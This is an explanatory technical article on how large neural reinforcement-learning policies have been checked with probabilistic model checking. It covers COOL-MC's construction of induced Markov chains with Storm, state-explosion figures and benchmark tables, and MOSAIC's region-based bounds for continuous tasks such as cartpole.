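# How large a neural reinforcement-learning policy probabilistic model checking has handled

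## What is checked and how its size is measured

Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a system with random behaviour meets a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model and the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then computes the probability from the whole model instead of estimating it from trial runs. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, list noisy sensors, degrading hardware and randomised distributed protocols among the reasons to use such models. Since about 2020, researchers have also applied the technique to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in grid worlds, simple control tasks and small planning problems.

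In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase them. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Here the rule is usually a neural network. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, describe the common arrangement, in which the network scores each action in the current state and the agent takes the one with the highest score. They also note that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls, such as labelling one image. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input, so a safety question about a policy concerns the network and its environment together.

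A good training score does not show that a policy meets a probabilistic requirement. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must, with probability at least 0.99, reach its goal without colliding. A reward function can penalise collisions, but it only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce the 0.99 bound.

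### From decision process to Markov chain

Probabilistic model checking represents the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, one of them initial; a set of actions; and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that are relevant to the requirement. Verification does not require the rewards used in training.

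Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only probabilistic transitions remain, and these form the induced Markov chain. The chain needs to contain only the reachable states, which are those the policy can enter with positive probability from the initial state.

For example, a robot on an icy path can be in one of four states: the start A, a halfway point B, a goal G or a hole H. At A it has one action, which leads to B with probability 0.8 and to H with probability 0.2. At B it can walk or jump. Walking leads to G with probability 0.5 and back to A with probability 0.5. Jumping leads to G with probability 0.8 and to H with probability 0.2. Once the robot reaches G or H, it stays there. This MDP has four states and eight transitions. A policy that walks at B induces a Markov chain with the same four states and six transitions.

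### Requirements and equations

Most of the requirements in this field are formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A formula combines a bound on a probability with a property of paths. For Gross's robot, the requirement is P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal), where U means "until". The robot must reach the goal without colliding first, with a probability of at least 0.99. The simpler "eventually" operator, F or ◇, expresses reachability, so P≤0.01 (F collision) limits the probability of ever colliding to 1%. One can also leave out the bound and ask for the probability itself, which PRISM's manual page *The P operator* writes as P=? [F collision]. A property with a step limit, such as P=? [F<=100 collision], has a finite horizon, while one without a limit has an unbounded horizon.

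To find the unbounded probability of reaching a bad state, let x(s) be that probability starting from state s, and let P(s, t) be the chance of moving from s to t in one step. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is itself bad;
- x(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state;
- x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t), summed over all next states t, in every other case.

These linear equations have exactly one solution, by a standard theorem that *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) restates. The second line is needed for uniqueness because, without it, a state such as G, which leads only to itself, would give x(G) = x(G), which any number satisfies.

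For the walking robot, x(H) = 1 and x(G) = 0, which leaves two unknowns:

x(A) = 0.2 + 0.8 · x(B)
x(B) = 0.5 · x(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x(A) = 0.2 + 0.4 · x(A), so x(A) = 1/3 and x(B) = 1/6. A policy that jumps at B has x(B) = 0.2 and x(A) = 0.36, so walking is a little safer. A model checker can also search over all policies, in which case each equation takes the minimum or maximum over the available actions. Checking a trained network is simpler because the network fixes the action in each state.

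With a horizon of k steps, the same sum is computed step by step, starting from zero. The probability of falling within k steps is the weighted average of the next states' probabilities of falling within k − 1 steps. The probability that the walking robot has fallen in is 0.2 after one step, 0.28 after three, 0.312 after five and 0.330 after nine, and it approaches one third as the number of steps grows.

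By default, model checkers also solve the unbounded problem by repeating the update, a method known as value iteration, and stop when the values hardly change. This can make them stop too early. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran the two leading model checkers on a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75. With the precision set to one millionth, both returned 0.7248 because the values were changing so slowly that they met the stopping rule early. Approaching the answer from below and above at once gave a correct result but took roughly 300,000 iterations. In this literature, "exact" generally means computed from the whole model, up to an error of this kind.

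The two model checkers were PRISM and Storm, which also do most of the solving in this field. Each takes a model and a property as input. The model is usually written in the PRISM language, in which the modeller declares variables with finite ranges and writes commands that change them. For instance, the line `[west] s=5 -> 1 : (s'=4);` in a PRISM tutorial lets a robot at position 5 move west to position 4 with probability 1. Storm also reads the JANI exchange format and models written in Python, as Volk and colleagues show. The model checker builds the explicit list of states and transitions from this description and then solves the equations. The description doesn't include a neural network, so the network's choices have to be added to the model in some other way, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

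### Frozen Lake

The smallest real case is Frozen Lake, a standard reinforcement-learning exercise. The agent must cross a 4×4 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right without falling into any of four holes. According to the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* page, the agent in the slippery version moves in the chosen direction or either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3.

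Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) used *COOL-MC*, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, to train a network with four layers and 128 neurons on this task for 100,000 episodes and then check it. The MDP has 17 states and 152 transitions. The chain under the trained policy has 14 states and 34 transitions, and the probability of ending up in the water is 0.18.

The example is small enough to redo by hand. Number the cells 0 to 15, row by row, which puts the holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. Since the agent never slips backwards, it can avoid a neighbouring hole by heading directly away from it. Only cell 6 defeats this trick, because it has a hole on either side. A good policy gets from the start to cell 9 without any risk, and the danger begins there, since the agent may slip from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 6. Cells 0 to 4 and cell 8 all lead safely to 9, so they share its value. Five equations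 remain:

3 · x(9) = x(9) + x(10) + x(13)
3 · x(10) = x(6) + x(9) + x(14)
3 · x(6) = 1 + x(9) + x(10)
3 · x(13) = x(9) + x(13) + x(14)
3 · x(14) = x(13) + x(14)

The solution is x(9) = 3/17, or 0.176, which rounds to the published 0.18. The other details fit as well. From cell 10 the chance of reaching the goal comes out at 13/17, or 0.765, and Gross and colleagues give 0.76. Their policy, like this one, falls in only at cell 5, coming from cell 6. It therefore never enters the other three holes, and 17 states less three leaves 14. (The grid has 16 cells; the seventeenth state is presumably a bookkeeping state in the PRISM model.)

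The 0.18 probability of falling in is less informative than the probability of reaching the goal, because an agent that always chooses "up" slides back and forth along the top row forever, never falling in but never reaching the goal. Gross computed the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can attain as 0.822, using 0.33 instead of 1/3 for the intended direction, so the trained network is about as good as a policy can be. This was not apparent from the training record. The best average reward over 100 consecutive episodes was 0.56, where reaching the goal earns 1, but the training episodes included random exploratory moves that the finished policy does not make.

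### Four measures of size

"How large" can refer to at least four things, and a result may be large in one and tiny in another.

Papers most often report the number of states and transitions. These counts can describe either the full MDP or the induced chain, and they also depend on the requirement being checked. Gross's taxi task, on a 5×5 grid, has 8,560 states when the requirement is to complete two jobs and 16,496 when it is to complete three. It has 6,880 for two jobs with a fuel reserve, because Storm stops exploring wherever the requirement has already been met or has failed. Transitions are worth counting separately because the model checker stores a probability for each one and they usually outnumber the states.

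Network size is the number of layers, the number of neurons per layer or the total number of weights. It does not necessarily increase with the size of the environment. Gross had language models write the weights of small networks directly. On Frozen Lake, a network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and 100 weights and biases reached the same optimum of 0.822. The taxi networks have two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and 1,606 weights and biases.

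The horizon is the number of steps over which the requirement applies. An unbounded horizon poses little difficulty in an explicit finite chain, as the equations above show. It is harder for methods that approximate, because their errors can build up from step to step. The horizon used in checking may also differ from the one used in training. For example, the standard Frozen Lake ends each episode after 100 steps, but the 0.18 was calculated without a time limit.

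The last measure is the environment: how many variables it has, whether they are discrete or continuous, and how faithfully the model represents the task. A familiar name can make an environment seem larger than it is. For example, the COOL-MC benchmarks include the Atari game *James Bond*, but its state is an image of three by six pixels plus one auxiliary variable.

State counts from different methods are not directly comparable. A reachable concrete state is a single exact configuration, such as "agent on cell 9", and the model checker computes its probability directly. In a continuous environment, where a cart may stand at any of infinitely many positions, some methods divide the space into regions and treat each region as one abstract state. A thousand regions may then cover infinitely many concrete states, but the result is usually a bound on the probability, and the bound is loose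 if the regions are coarse. Other methods train a small latent model to stand in for the environment. Its states are learned codes, and a probability computed on them applies to the real environment only to the extent that the latent model matches it. All these counts measure how much work the solver did, but only the count of concrete states also measures how much of the environment the check covered.

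### State explosion

State counts matter so much because they can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A state assigns a value to every variable, so a model with n variables of v values each has up to vⁿ states. Ten yes-or-no variables give up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. Ten variables of ten values each give up to 10¹⁰, and a single list of probabilities for that many states takes 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, before the program stores any transitions. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this growth the "state explosion problem". It affects all model checking, but *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* (2015) notes that it particularly affects probabilistic model checking, because of the added numerical work.

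One of the COOL-MC benchmarks matches the formula exactly. An agent and two moving obstacles share a square grid, so each state has six coordinates. The chain under the trained policy has 10⁶ = 1,000,000 states on a 10×10 grid and 12⁶ = 2,985,984 on a 12×12 grid, so adding two cells to each side nearly triples the number of states. Adding a third obstacle to the 10×10 grid would add two coordinates and multiply the count by 100.

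The formula gives only an upper bound on the number of states, since many combinations of values may never occur. The model checker needs to store only the states reachable from the initial one, and a fixed policy can make many more unreachable, as it did with three of the four holes in Frozen Lake.

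## Building the policy's Markov chain state by state

The simplest way to keep unreachable states out of the model is to start at the initial state and work outward, querying the network at each new state and following only the action it picks. COOL-MC, which Gross and colleagues released in 2022, works this way and has produced what still appears to be the largest exact Markov chain of a neural policy.

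### The algorithm

COOL-MC is a Python wrapper around Storm and OpenAI Gym, a library of standard reinforcement-learning environments. It takes an MDP in the PRISM language, a trained network and a requirement. The user can train the network in a Gym environment or on the PRISM model itself, in which case COOL-MC simulates the model one step at a time without building the whole MDP.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the checking procedure in pseudocode. For a state s it runs as follows:

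1. If the chain already contains s, or if s has no bearing on the requirement, go no further.
2. Otherwise, add s to the chain and query the network for its action there.
3. For each state t that this action can lead to, copy the transition from s to t and its probability from the MDP into the chain, then apply the whole procedure to t.

The procedure starts with the initial state and continues until it finds no new states. COOL-MC then passes the completed chain to Storm, which solves the equations.

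In the example of the robot on the icy path, COOL-MC starts at A, where only one action is available. It stores the transitions to B and H, then moves on to B. If the network selects walking there, COOL-MC stores the transitions to G and back to A, finds that A is already in the chain, processes G and H, and finishes. It never explores the jump, so two of the MDP's eight transitions are never stored in memory. The saving is trivial here, but with dozens of actions in each of a million states, it can determine whether the model fits into memory.

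Storm's model builder calls a Python function at every state, and this function runs the network. Storm suits this kind of extension because it has a modular design and a Python interface, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues explain in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). Storm receives only the chosen action, not the weights, so a bigger network slows each query but does not change how the chain is built. Anything that turns a state into an action can replace the network, even a language model, as in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025).

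### What is exact, and what the result assumes

The chain contains every successor with positive probability, however small, and each probability comes unchanged from the MDP. COOL-MC does not sample runs or simplify the network, so the only error is numerical error in Storm's solver. This precision matters most for rare events. In a study of bridge maintenance discussed below, the probability that a trained policy ever exhausts its repair budget is 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, so it would happen about once in a million simulated runs.

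The chain describes only the policy's behaviour. Gross and colleagues trained several networks on the same examples from different random starting weights, and found that some produced identical chains while relying on different input features. Any requirement checked on that chain has the same result for all of these networks. They may still behave differently once the environment changes, and combining several of them into one policy proved more robust to such changes than using a single one.

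The result also depends on how accurately someone has written the MDP. COOL-MC does not check whether the PRISM model matches the environment in which the network was trained, so a mistake in the model carries over into an otherwise exact answer. The numbers in the model can also be unreliable. For the bridge study, Gross took some deterioration rates from earlier work and made up the rest, and warns against reading much into the absolute figures.

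States and actions must both be discrete. A cart that can stand anywhere on a track, for example, has infinitely many positions, so the procedure would never finish listing them. The policy must also be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. A treatment policy that considers how a patient has responded over the past two days does not qualify. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, suggests including the relevant history in the state, which works but increases the number of states and transitions.

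A network scores all actions, including those unavailable in the current state, and may pick one of these. In the bridge study, the simulator then takes the first available action in alphabetical order. Given how Gross labels the actions, this means leaving all the bridges alone. The probability Storm computes therefore applies to the network combined with this rule, and an operator who handled unavailable actions differently would be running a different policy.

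### Collision avoidance

Gross and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory to compute the expected number of steps until a collision in the collision-avoidance benchmark. On an n×n grid, the benchmark's chain has n⁶ states.

| Grid | States in chain | Transitions in chain | Build time | States per second | Check time | Expected steps to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 322 | 226 s | 471 |
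| 11×11 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 453 | 314 s | 546 |
| 12×12 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | 451 | failed | none |

The full MDP for the 10×10 grid has 1,077,628 states, so the policy removes only 7% of them. But Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP and checked the chain without difficulty, because the MDP has 118.6 million transitions and the chain has a quarter as many. The agent has four possible moves in each state, and the network chooses one.

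The number of transitions probably also explains why Storm could not check the 12×12 chain, which COOL-MC finished building after an hour and fifty minutes. If each transition takes 16 bytes, half for the probability and half for the number of the next state, 89 million of them fill about 1.4 GB. The solver and the laptop's other programs need memory on top of that. The laptop's limit lay between 52 and 89 million transitions.

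The largest chain that COOL-MC has both built and checked is therefore the one for the 11×11 grid, with 1,771,561 states. It also built the chain for the 12×12 grid, its largest at 2,985,984 states, but did not check it.

A larger machine could handle larger grids, but the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. Even a 20×20 grid with only two obstacles has 64 million states. At 451 states per second, building the chain would take 39 hours. At about 30 transitions per state, it would take up about 31 GB, which an ordinary server could hold.

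The policy is a network with four layers of 512 neurons. According to the training settings that Gross and colleagues list, it was trained on a 5×5 grid where the agent never slipped. In the checks, the agent slipped and stayed in place with probability 0.1, and most of the positions had not occurred in training. The state counts are still valid because the chain records the network's actions whether or not they are sensible. But the expected collision times provide little evidence of how well an agent trained on the larger grids would do.

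*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) takes the common view that formal verification is intractable for high-dimensional or long-horizon settings. The claim concerns requirements in linear temporal logic, which a checker turns into an automaton and multiplies with the model. For an explicit chain and the simpler requirements used here, the survey is right about dimension, since the number of states grows as n⁶, but the horizon is much less of a problem. Storm computed the expected time to a collision, which has no step limit, for 1.77 million states in just over five minutes.

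### How much a policy cuts away

The saving is only 7%, and it shrinks to 5% on the 12×12 grid, probably because the network controls only one of the three moving objects. The obstacles wander over the whole grid whatever the agent does, so nearly every combination of positions eventually occurs.

In 2026, Gross modelled the ordering of blood platelets with data from a Dutch regional blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so a blood bank has to avoid running out without ordering so many that some go to waste. A state records the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and which half of the daily cycle the model is in. Multiplying the ranges of these variables gives 14 × 31⁶, or about 12.4 billion combinations. A cap on the total stock rules out most of them, and the MDP has 1,684,220 states. A trained network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons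 reaches 5,209 of these states, or 0.3%.

The network achieves this because its past orders largely determine the stock on the shelves, which makes up most of the state. Demand is random, but a fixed policy places the same order whenever the same situation recurs, and seven of the possible order sizes never occur. As a result, the stock presumably stays within a fairly narrow range, and the many states with unusual mixtures of old and fresh platelets never come up.

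The three-bridge study lies in between. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and every year for 20 years the policy decides which bridges to repair or replace from a shared budget. Gross trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons. The policy's Markov chain has 27,856 states, 18% of the 156,579 in the MDP, and COOL-MC built and checked it in 51 seconds. The number of transitions falls much further, from 50.9 million to 227,468, because the policy picks one of up to 63 affordable combinations of repairs in each state.

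As in the taxi task, the number of states depends on the requirement being checked. The chain has 27,856 states for checking whether any bridge ever fails, 13,766 for whether any ever reaches "critical" condition, and only 5,174 for whether any ever falls into poor condition. The poor-condition case takes 6.5 seconds.

In the sepsis study, the trained policy reaches all 717 states in the model, so restricting the chain to reachable states removes none of them. Other researchers derived the model from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, and its actions are 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. An artificial initial state distributes incoming patients over the clinical states in the proportions found in the data, so the treatment has little effect on which states can occur. The number of transitions still falls from 112,821 to 35,045.

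The reduction in states is largest in a simplified Pokémon battle where two trained agents take turns. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, started from an endgame in which each side has 20 hit points and one healing potion left. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 31,502,736 states, while the Markov chain under the two trained networks has 6,720 states.

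| Task | States in MDP | States in chain | Share of states kept | Share of transitions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 100% | 31% |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 93% | 25% |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 93% | 35% |
| Three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 14% | 7% |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 3% | 1% |
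| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Platelet ordering | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pokémon endgame | 31,502,736 | 6,720 | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The two Atari titles in the table are small PRISM models inspired by the games. In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, and each state is a grid of numbers marking the player, the objects and the empty space. The 2022 checks on both games covered only the first 15 steps. Building the Markov chain for James Bond still took 1,997 seconds, at 80 states per second, while checking it took 0.28 seconds.

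Even when the method gives a large saving, the full MDP may still be small enough to analyse. In all three of the 2026 studies, Storm could analyse it on a machine with 16 GB of memory. For the platelets and the bridges, this analysis showed that much safer policies exist than the trained ones. The platelet network runs out of stock within 200 steps (100 days) with a probability of 2.9%, while the lowest possible probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bridge network lets a bridge fail with a probability of 3.5%, against a minimum of zero. These comparisons are somewhat unfair because the networks' training also penalised waste or repair costs, while the optimal policies were optimised only for safety.

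The sepsis network does match the optimum, a survival probability of 0.8751. However, Gross first trained it to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed, and then replaced every suboptimal action it tried during further training. For these three models, building the policy's chain showed what the network does, but the full MDP also fit in memory. The 10×10 collision grid and the Pokémon endgame are the cases where the full MDP was too large but the chain was not.

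### Changing what the network observes

The same loop can handle some what-if questions, such as what happens if a taxi's fuel gauge cannot tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. At each of these levels, COOL-MC can include every action that the network would take at any of the three. Some states then have several actions, so the result is a small MDP instead of a chain, and Storm returns the lowest and highest probability of an event such as running out of fuel. Gross and colleagues found that these bounds move closer together when the gauge groups fewer levels together.

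COOL-MC can also replace an input before it reaches the network. Gross used this to test whether the bridge policy needs precise inspections. Reducing the first bridge's ten condition levels to three changed the failure probability from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so the policy does not need the finer scale for that bridge.

Such changes can add a lot of time. When Gross changed the policy's input so that it always gave the same year of the four-year budget cycle, the chains had 18,218 to 27,210 states, no more than usual, but took 30 to 42 minutes, compared with 44 seconds for a similar chain without the change. The network was the same in both cases, so the extra time must have been spent in the code around it.

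### Policies that choose at random

Everything so far concerns policies that always take the same action in the same state. Many popular training methods, including proximal policy optimisation (the method behind the platelet and bridge policies), produce networks that assign a probability to each action and then draw one at random. COOL-MC originally handled such a network by always taking its most probable action. The result is exact for a policy that acts this way, but not for one that chooses at random.

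Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the procedure to cover the random choice. At each state, COOL-MC now follows every action to which the network gives a positive probability. It then combines the network's randomness with that of the environment:

P(s, t) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t), summed over all actions a,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that this action leads to t.

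On the icy path, suppose the network walks at B with probability 0.7 and jumps with probability 0.3. From B the robot reaches G with probability 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.59, returns to A with probability 0.35 and falls into the hole H with probability 0.06. The chain for the robot that always walks had no transition from B to H. The result is still an ordinary Markov chain, and solving it as before gives a probability of about 0.344 of falling in from A, between 0.333 for the robot that always walks and 0.36 for the one that always jumps.

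In larger models, extra transitions lead to extra states, which have their own transitions. Gross and Spieker compared both versions of the same trained networks with the full MDP.

| Task and requirement | Most probable action: states, time | Random choice: states, time | Full MDP: states, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reach the other side | 123, 2.5 s | 496, 11 s | 496, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber, ever collide | 8,192, 146 s | 40,960, 1,313 s | 40,960, 0.4 s |
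| Avoidance, collide within 100 steps | 625, 1.5 s | 15,625, 1,325 s | 15,625, 2.0 s |

When the policy samples its actions, the chain has the same number of states as the full MDP in every row. The usual output layer of such a network gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the policy can reach every state that any policy could reach. Building only the reachable part therefore saves no states, only some transitions that merge when the actions are combined.

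The avoidance task, which is the collision benchmark on a 5×5 grid, shows how large the change can be. With one agent and two obstacles, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible states. The chain built from only the most probable actions has 5⁴ = 625 states, the number of ways to place the two obstacles alone, so the agent evidently stays in one cell while the obstacles move. When the agent chooses at random, it can reach any cell.

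Checking only the most probable action in each state gives a smaller chain, but the result can be a poor estimate for a policy that samples its actions. The two versions agree for Freeway (0.7) and avoidance (0.84). In Crazy Climber, however, the most probable actions never lead to a collision, while the policy that samples its actions collides with probability 1, because without a time limit, a small but persistent chance of a bad move makes a collision certain. If the random choice only served exploration during training, it is better to switch it off in the finished agent and check the smaller chain.

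### Larger chains since 2022

No later study appears to have checked a larger chain built this way from a neural policy than the 1,771,561-state one from 2022. The largest chains in later studies have 40,960 states for the random Crazy Climber policy (2024), 6,720 for the Pokémon endgame (2025) and 27,987 for the three bridges with a budget one unit larger (2026).

The most ambitious attempt was a complete Pokémon battle, in which each side starts with 100 hit points, three healing potions and a limited number of special attacks. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP. COOL-MC was still building the chain when Gross stopped it after 24 hours. It had taken 401 seconds on the endgame's 6,720 states, or about 17 states per second. At that rate it would have processed about 1.4 million states in 24 hours, so the complete chain is probably larger than that.

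These results don't establish a few million states as an upper limit. The experiments ran on laptops or in containers with at most 16 GB of memory, and the later studies aimed to answer new kinds of questions, such as which inputs a policy relies on, rather than to build larger chains. Build speed is the more immediate obstacle. Gross and colleagues identified it as the bottleneck in 2022, and the bridge study built 545 states per second, not much more than the 453 for the 11×11 grid.

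Storm itself accounts for little of the running time. It built and checked the full avoidance MDP in 2 seconds, while the random policy's chain, with the same 15,625 states and fewer transitions, took 22 minutes. Gross and Spieker attribute the longer times to the growing number of states and transitions. That can only be part of the explanation, because the random policy's chain has 25 times as many states and about 100 times as many transitions as the chain of the most probable actions, but took almost 900 times as long. The rest must come from the repeated exchange between Storm, the Python code and the network. The published procedure queries the network one state at a time, although neural networks process large batches of inputs far more efficiently. Querying all newly found states together would be an obvious remedy and would leave the resulting chain unchanged.

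## Covering a continuous state space with regions

COOL-MC cannot handle tasks with continuous variables, because it would never finish listing their states. In cartpole, a standard control exercise, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A state consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pendulum task, in which the agent keeps a pivoting pole upright, has two variables, angle and angular velocity.

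From a single exact starting state, a controller can reach only finitely many states in a few steps. If every action has two possible results, seven steps lead to at most 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 254 further states. But a controller has to work from a range of starting positions, each leading to its own set of later states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by treating whole regions as states.

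### Why regions give an upper bound

The MOSAIC algorithm covers the state space with boxes. A box gives an interval for each variable, such as an angle between 0.02 and 0.04 radians and an angular velocity between 0.1 and 0.3 radians per second. Each box becomes one abstract state of a finite model.

The network may push left in one part of a box and right in another, so MOSAIC divides the box into pieces within which the network always picks the same action. These pieces become the choices of an MDP. To compute the maximum probability of failure, the model checker takes the worst piece of the box at every step. The MDP has these choices because the model no longer records where in the box the system is, not because the agent is free to choose its action, which the network has already fixed.

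Bacci and Parker made both tasks probabilistic by adding a fault. Each action is "sticky", meaning it takes effect twice with probability 0.2. A piece therefore has two successor boxes, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A box counts as failed if any of its states is a failure state.

For any state s in a box B, and any horizon of k steps, the soundness theorem states that

P(s fails within k steps) ≤ Pmax(B fails within k steps).

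The proof is by induction on k. With no steps left, only states that have already failed count, and any box containing one also counts as failed. For k steps, we assume that the theorem holds for k − 1. The state s lies in one of the pieces of B, and the network picks the same action throughout that piece. Each result of the action has the same probability in the model as in the real system, and it takes s to a state inside the matching successor box. By assumption, the bound for that box is at least as high as the new state's true failure probability. The weighted average of these bounds is therefore at least as high as the true failure probability of s, and taking the maximum over all pieces cannot lower it.

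One calculation covers every starting position in the box, whereas COOL-MC starts from a single state. But the theorem does not establish how tight the bound is, so a bound of 0.3 may reflect a real danger or only boxes that are too coarse. A bound of zero does prove that the system cannot fail within k steps.

### Splitting, successors and refinement

To find the pieces, MOSAIC takes one action at a time and adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks that action. It calculates a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box, which becomes harder as the network grows. If both bounds are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it never does. If zero lies between them, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and repeats the calculation on each half, until every piece is settled or has reached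 a minimum size. This produces large pieces where the network always picks the same action and many small ones along the boundaries between actions.

MOSAIC then computes where each piece leads using interval arithmetic, which works with intervals instead of exact numbers. For the example box above and a time step of 0.05 seconds, the angle grows by between 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.005 and 0.05 · 0.3 = 0.015 radians, so it ends up between 0.025 and 0.055. The new box contains every real successor, as the theorem requires, but it also contains some states that the system cannot reach. One such state has the largest angle and the lowest velocity, which is impossible because only a fast-moving pole gets to 0.055.

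The algorithm repeats this for each new box until it reaches the horizon or a box touches the failure region. It keeps an index of all the boxes so far so that it can skip areas it has already analysed. PRISM then solves the finished MDP.

If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC refines the model by splitting that box into smaller ones, rebuilding the part of the MDP that follows from them and solving it again. Smaller starting boxes have smaller successors, which are less likely to touch the failure region or straddle a boundary between two actions. Refinement ends when every starting box meets the required threshold or has reached a minimum size.

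### Seven steps of cartpole and pendulum

Bacci and Parker trained networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so the cartpole network had 8,770 weights and biases. They checked the pendulum and cartpole tasks over horizons of up to seven steps on a four-core computer with 64 GB of memory. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole model had up to about 75,000 abstract states and took roughly 30 minutes. The bound was zero for a large part of the pendulum's starting region, and refinement enlarged that part.

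Cartpole has twice as many variables as the pendulum but needed only a third as many boxes. The number of boxes also depends on how often the boundaries between actions cut through them, which may explain the difference.

The 225,000 boxes are about an eighth as many as the states in the largest chain COOL-MC has checked, but they cover only seven steps. Training episodes in the same study lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the check covers 0.7% of a full episode. In the standard version of cartpole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so seven steps take 0.14 seconds. Even if the controller will eventually drop the pole, the pole may well still be standing by then.

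A seven-step bound of zero would hold for unlimited time if every box at step seven lay inside the starting region, because the same argument would then apply to each following seven steps. MOSAIC does not test whether the boxes meet this condition.

### Policies that choose at random

MOSAIC requires a network that always picks the same action in the same state. Dividing a box by action is not enough for networks that draw their action at random, because the probability of each action changes gradually across states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) replaces the ordinary MDP with an interval MDP, which gives only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability.

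For example, suppose the network pushes left with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on where in the region the system is, and otherwise pushes right. Suppose also that the bound on the probability of failure is 0.1 after a push to the left and 0.5 after a push to the right. The model checker uses the least favourable probability of pushing left, 0.6, which gives a bound of 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.26. Using 0.8 instead would give 0.18.

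The bound is sound for the same reason as before: the true probabilities lie within the intervals, so the worst case over the intervals cannot be lower than the truth. (The published proof takes the upper end of every interval at once, and those values usually add up to more than 1. The argument works if one takes the network's true probabilities instead.)

Wide intervals give useless bounds, so the program splits each region until no action's probability varies within a piece by more than a chosen threshold. It first samples 1,000 points in the region and queries the network at each. If an action's sampled probabilities differ by more than the threshold, the program makes the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Otherwise, it calculates the exact range, which takes much longer.

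The shape of the regions matters too. Besides boxes, Bacci and Parker tried octagons, whose diagonal sides can limit the sum or difference of two variables. They also tried template polyhedra, the most general of the three, whose sides can face in any fixed set of directions. They chose these directions to follow the boundaries in the network's behaviour.

They tested the method on three tasks, generally using the longest horizon that they could check within three hours:

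- In the bouncing-ball task, the agent hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the horizon is 20 steps.
- In the cruise-control task, the agent follows a car that travels at a constant 28 metres per second, and can only speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second each second. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the horizon is 7 steps.
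- The pendulum has a network of the same size and a horizon of 6 steps.

Using boxes gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability that the ball stops bouncing, from the larger of two starting regions. Using octagons with the same policy proved that the probability is zero, so the 0.63 was due entirely to the shape of the regions.

That result for boxes came from a version of the method that saves time by merging. Whenever a new region lies entirely inside one that the program has already visited, it uses the older, larger region instead. Without merging, boxes gave a bound of 0.006, but the model grew from 7,796 to 23,337 abstract states and the time from 30 to 91 minutes. The cruise-control results show the same trade-off, here with action probabilities that vary by at most 0.33 within a region:

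| Shape | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on collision probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Template polyhedra | no | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 min |
| Boxes | yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagons | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Template polyhedra | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 min |

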